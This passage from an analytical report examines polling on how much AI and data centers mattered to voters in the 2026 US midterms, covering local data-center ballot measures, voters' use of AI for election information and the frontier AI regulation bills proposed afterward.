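Even 35% overstates how many people voted on AI, since respondents could name as many issues as they liked. Few people choose AI when pollsters ask for only one issue. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16. The cost of living came first with 29%, while 1% picked AI and another 3% made it their second choice. The share was also 1% in May, when Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested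 districts what Congress should make its top priority. The four earlier rounds of that survey had not offered AI as an answer.

Both those polls came before the July cyberattack and the September warnings, so AI may have mattered to more people by the fall. But two large surveys from the last days of the campaign suggest that it still ranked far below the top issues.

The first is the AP Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS conducted for the AP and six other news organizations. WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), an AP story, describes it as a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. SSRS interviewed some of them in advance and others at polling places in 15 states. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy was.

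EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026) adds that about 1 in 10 voters chose immigration, about the same share chose health care, and few chose crime or foreign policy. AI isn't among these six issues, either because the survey did not offer it or because very few voters picked it.

If AI was missing from the list, the survey can't show that voters didn't care about it. A voter afraid of losing a job to AI would probably have picked the economy, and one who thought AI companies had too much power might have picked democracy. But the top four answers add up to roughly 90%, which leaves little room for another issue, and most people who chose them had reasons other than AI. About half of voters said the cost of living was crucial to their choice for Congress, and about half said the same of government corruption.

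The second is a Reuters/Ipsos poll, also reported in the EconoTimes article, which asked about people's own votes rather than the country's problems. Among registered voters, 48% named the cost of living as the top factor in their decision, 26% named democratic norms and 13% named immigration. The remaining 13% covers everything else, including AI, health care, the war and crime.

Gallup's October survey of registered voters gives more support to the idea that AI mattered, although the relevant item was the construction of data centers. EconoTimes reports that 30% called this extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of Gallup's list. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives 50% each for the economy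 and health care, almost certainly from the same survey.

| Survey | What people could choose | Leading answer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | One issue | Cost of living, 29% | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June | A first and a second issue | Cost of living, 46% | 4% |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes and Khatib, October | Any number rated "extremely important" | Economy and health care, 50% each | Data-center construction, 30% |
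| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes, October | Any number of issues | Economy, 85% | 35% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in EconoTimes, just before the election | One factor | Cost of living, 48% | Not among the answers reported |
| AP Voter Poll, in EconoTimes, October 19–November 3 | One issue | Economy, about 40% | Not among the answers reported |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because a small change in wording changes them a lot. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in a Pew survey called the economy "very important" to their vote. In Gallup's survey, 50% called it "extremely important". Khatib misreports Pew's 84% as the share who said "extremely important".

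Comparisons within a row are safer. Data-center construction got 60% as much support as the economy in Gallup's survey, while AI got about 40% as much in AP-NORC's. Voters may therefore have cared more about data-center construction than about AI.

### Could AI have changed the result?

ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) breaks down the House vote by group. Men were 46% of voters and split evenly between the parties. Women were 53% and favored Democrats by 58% to 40%. The remaining 1% favored them by 85% to 11%. The Democrats' national lead was therefore about

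0.46 × 0 + 0.53 × 18 + 0.01 × 74 = 10 points

Suppose 1% of voters chose a candidate because of AI alone, and three-quarters of them voted for a Democrat when they would otherwise have split evenly. That would have added half a point to the Democratic lead. If September's news had raised the share to 6%, AI would have added three points. AI can't have produced a lead of ten points unless it mattered to far more people than any of these surveys found.

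Voters gave many other reasons for their choices. About 4 in 10 told the AP Voter Poll that they meant their vote for Congress to show opposition to Trump, more than twice as many as meant it to show support. CBS News (2026) reports that the economic issues that helped elect Trump in 2024 hurt his party in 2026.

Young voters were roughly split between Trump and Harris in 2024, but about 7 in 10 voted for a Democrat for the House in 2026. Most of them said they were voting to oppose Trump, and about half were angry about the way things were going in the country. Those reasons are enough to explain the swing without AI, although young voters' worry about AI had grown quickly and may be part of what made some of them angry.

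A handful of votes can decide a single race. On the morning after the election, only dozens of votes separated the candidates in Mississippi's Senate race. AI could have decided a race that close, but so could other factors, such as the weather.

### The votes on data centers

Voters were much clearer when data centers themselves were on the ballot. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict construction. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

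These results are consistent with the low rankings for AI. A local measure is about one thing, so a voter can oppose a data center without deciding whether it matters more than the price of groceries, much as survey respondents can rate each issue separately. Electing a member of Congress is more like answering a forced-choice question, because one vote has to cover every issue.

The measures also don't show what people think about the speed of AI. Capital B's article lists utility bills, water use and air pollution as the opponents' reasons. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* adds noise and falling property values. Voters might have rejected a chemical plant that used as much power and water by the same margin. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and wants better ones can still vote against a noisy data center near their home.

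Conversely, a person who thinks AI is moving much too fast might still vote for a data center because the town needs the tax revenue, or because the company would otherwise build it somewhere else and the labs might not slow down at all.

In polls from the same week in September, 72% told Quinnipiac they opposed an AI data center in their community, while 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Even if everyone who said "too fast" also opposed a local data center, about 8% of adults opposed one without thinking AI was moving too fast. Among Republicans, the two opinions seem to have moved in opposite directions during 2026, with opposition to data centers rising and the share who said "too fast" falling.

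The 41 places that voted are also a poor sample of national opinion, because a measure usually reaches the ballot after a company has proposed a site and local people have organized against it. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters in its exit polls opposed building data centers in their community. CBS was one of the sponsors of the SSRS survey, so its exit polls probably draw on some of the same interviews.

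Data centers also came up in contests between candidates. PBS News found residents angry about them in Minnesota, Virginia and New Jersey, and candidates rushing to produce policies in response. It suggested that data centers "could be a defining issue in some races". Other candidates took positions on AI itself, including Mike Rogers in Michigan, who called for slower development. But nobody can tell from vote totals alone how many votes a candidate won because of a particular issue.

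NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll found a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, compared with a two-point lead on AI in AP-NORC's September poll.

Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the exit poll, has a reason to want Democrats to campaign against data centers. People who just voted for a Democrat may also say the party is better on most issues. In the AP Voter Poll, Democrats had at least a slight advantage on several major issues. The Democrats' advantage on data centers would be more convincing if it were larger than their advantage on other issues among the same voters.

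Researchers could better test whether data centers moved votes by comparing precincts near a proposed site with similar precincts farther away, and measuring how much each had shifted since 2024. If the precincts near the sites moved more toward candidates who opposed the projects, the data centers would be the likely reason. Even that would be evidence of how voters reacted to electricity bills and noise more than to frontier AI.

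### AI as a source of election information

AI could also affect an election by changing what voters know, whatever they think of the technology. AP-NORC's September poll asked whether people had used AI, or planned to, for four purposes. Labow reports these results:

- 21% to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot
- 12% to find out how to vote
- 10% to find out how to register
- 10% to decide whom to vote for

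The figures combine people who had already used AI for election information with people who only planned to, some of whom will not have done so. But the figures may also leave out people who got election information from the AI summaries above their search results and didn't count that as using AI.

AP-NORC and the nonprofit USAFacts surveyed 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10 (AP-NORC, 2026). The share who used AI chatbots daily rose from 6% in 2024 to 11%, and daily use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% to 15%. Many more watched television news every day, with 35% watching national network news and 34% watching local news, though the local share was down from 52% in 2019.

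In the AP-NORC poll, 21% had asked AI about a candidate or issue on the ballot, or planned to, while only 11% used chatbots daily. The first figure can be higher because it includes occasional users, who may need information about a ballot only once or twice in an election season. It is still surprisingly low, given that Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool. If everyone in AP-NORC's 21% was one of those users, only about 3 in 10 users had asked AI about a candidate or issue on the ballot, or planned to.

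Distrust is one likely reason. In the USAFacts survey, 49% of adults were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots and AI search results is reliable. But 46% thought AI would make complicated information easier to understand, which might appeal to voters facing a long ballot.

Demand for help may also be growing. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who said it was easy to find out how to register fell from 71% to 63%, and the share who said the same about how to cast a ballot fell from 63% to 54%. Both drops are larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. AP-NORC did not establish whether the people who had trouble were the ones who turned to AI.

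Ten percent had used AI to decide on a candidate or planned to, but the poll doesn't show how many people changed their minds. A biased chatbot could push many of them in the same direction, but a person can also ask which candidate fits their views, get the answer they expected and vote as they always would have. Mistakes about how to vote could do more direct harm, because a voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may not be able to vote at all, while one who gets a slanted description of a candidate can check it against other sources or ignore it.

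### What officials did after the poll

Trump sounded less dismissive of AI's risks in November than in September, when he called the fear of AI a hoax. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

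Trump announced his AI task force on October 4, four days before the AP-NORC poll results came out, so the poll can't have started this change. His condition about China also doesn't match the public's priorities, since competition with countries such as China ranked last among the six aims in the poll.

Earlier in the year, members of Congress had little reason to treat AI as an election issue. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, found that only 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for the cost of living.

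By December 4, however, members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes what they have in common. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
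- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model, which is a form of licensing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties through unintended actions.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the opinion AP-NORC measured, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

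None of the three is law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will have to be reintroduced. ABC News projected 54 Senate seats for the Democrats, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes if Trump rejects a bill as too strict. The new Congress will also hear more from voters about other issues than about AI. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that in October, about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted Congress to make lowering the cost of living a top priority, and about 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war with Iran.

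There is no evidence that AP-NORC's poll influenced Trump or the sponsors of these bills. News outlets reprinted the AP story about it, but many other polls had similar findings. When EconoTimes summarized public opinion on AI the day before the election, it cited Quinnipiac's figures on guardrails and safety standards instead of AP-NORC's 64%. If a sponsor quoted the 64% in a speech, that would show the number had reached Congress, but evidence of influence would require some sign that the sponsor had planned a weaker bill, or none, before seeing it.
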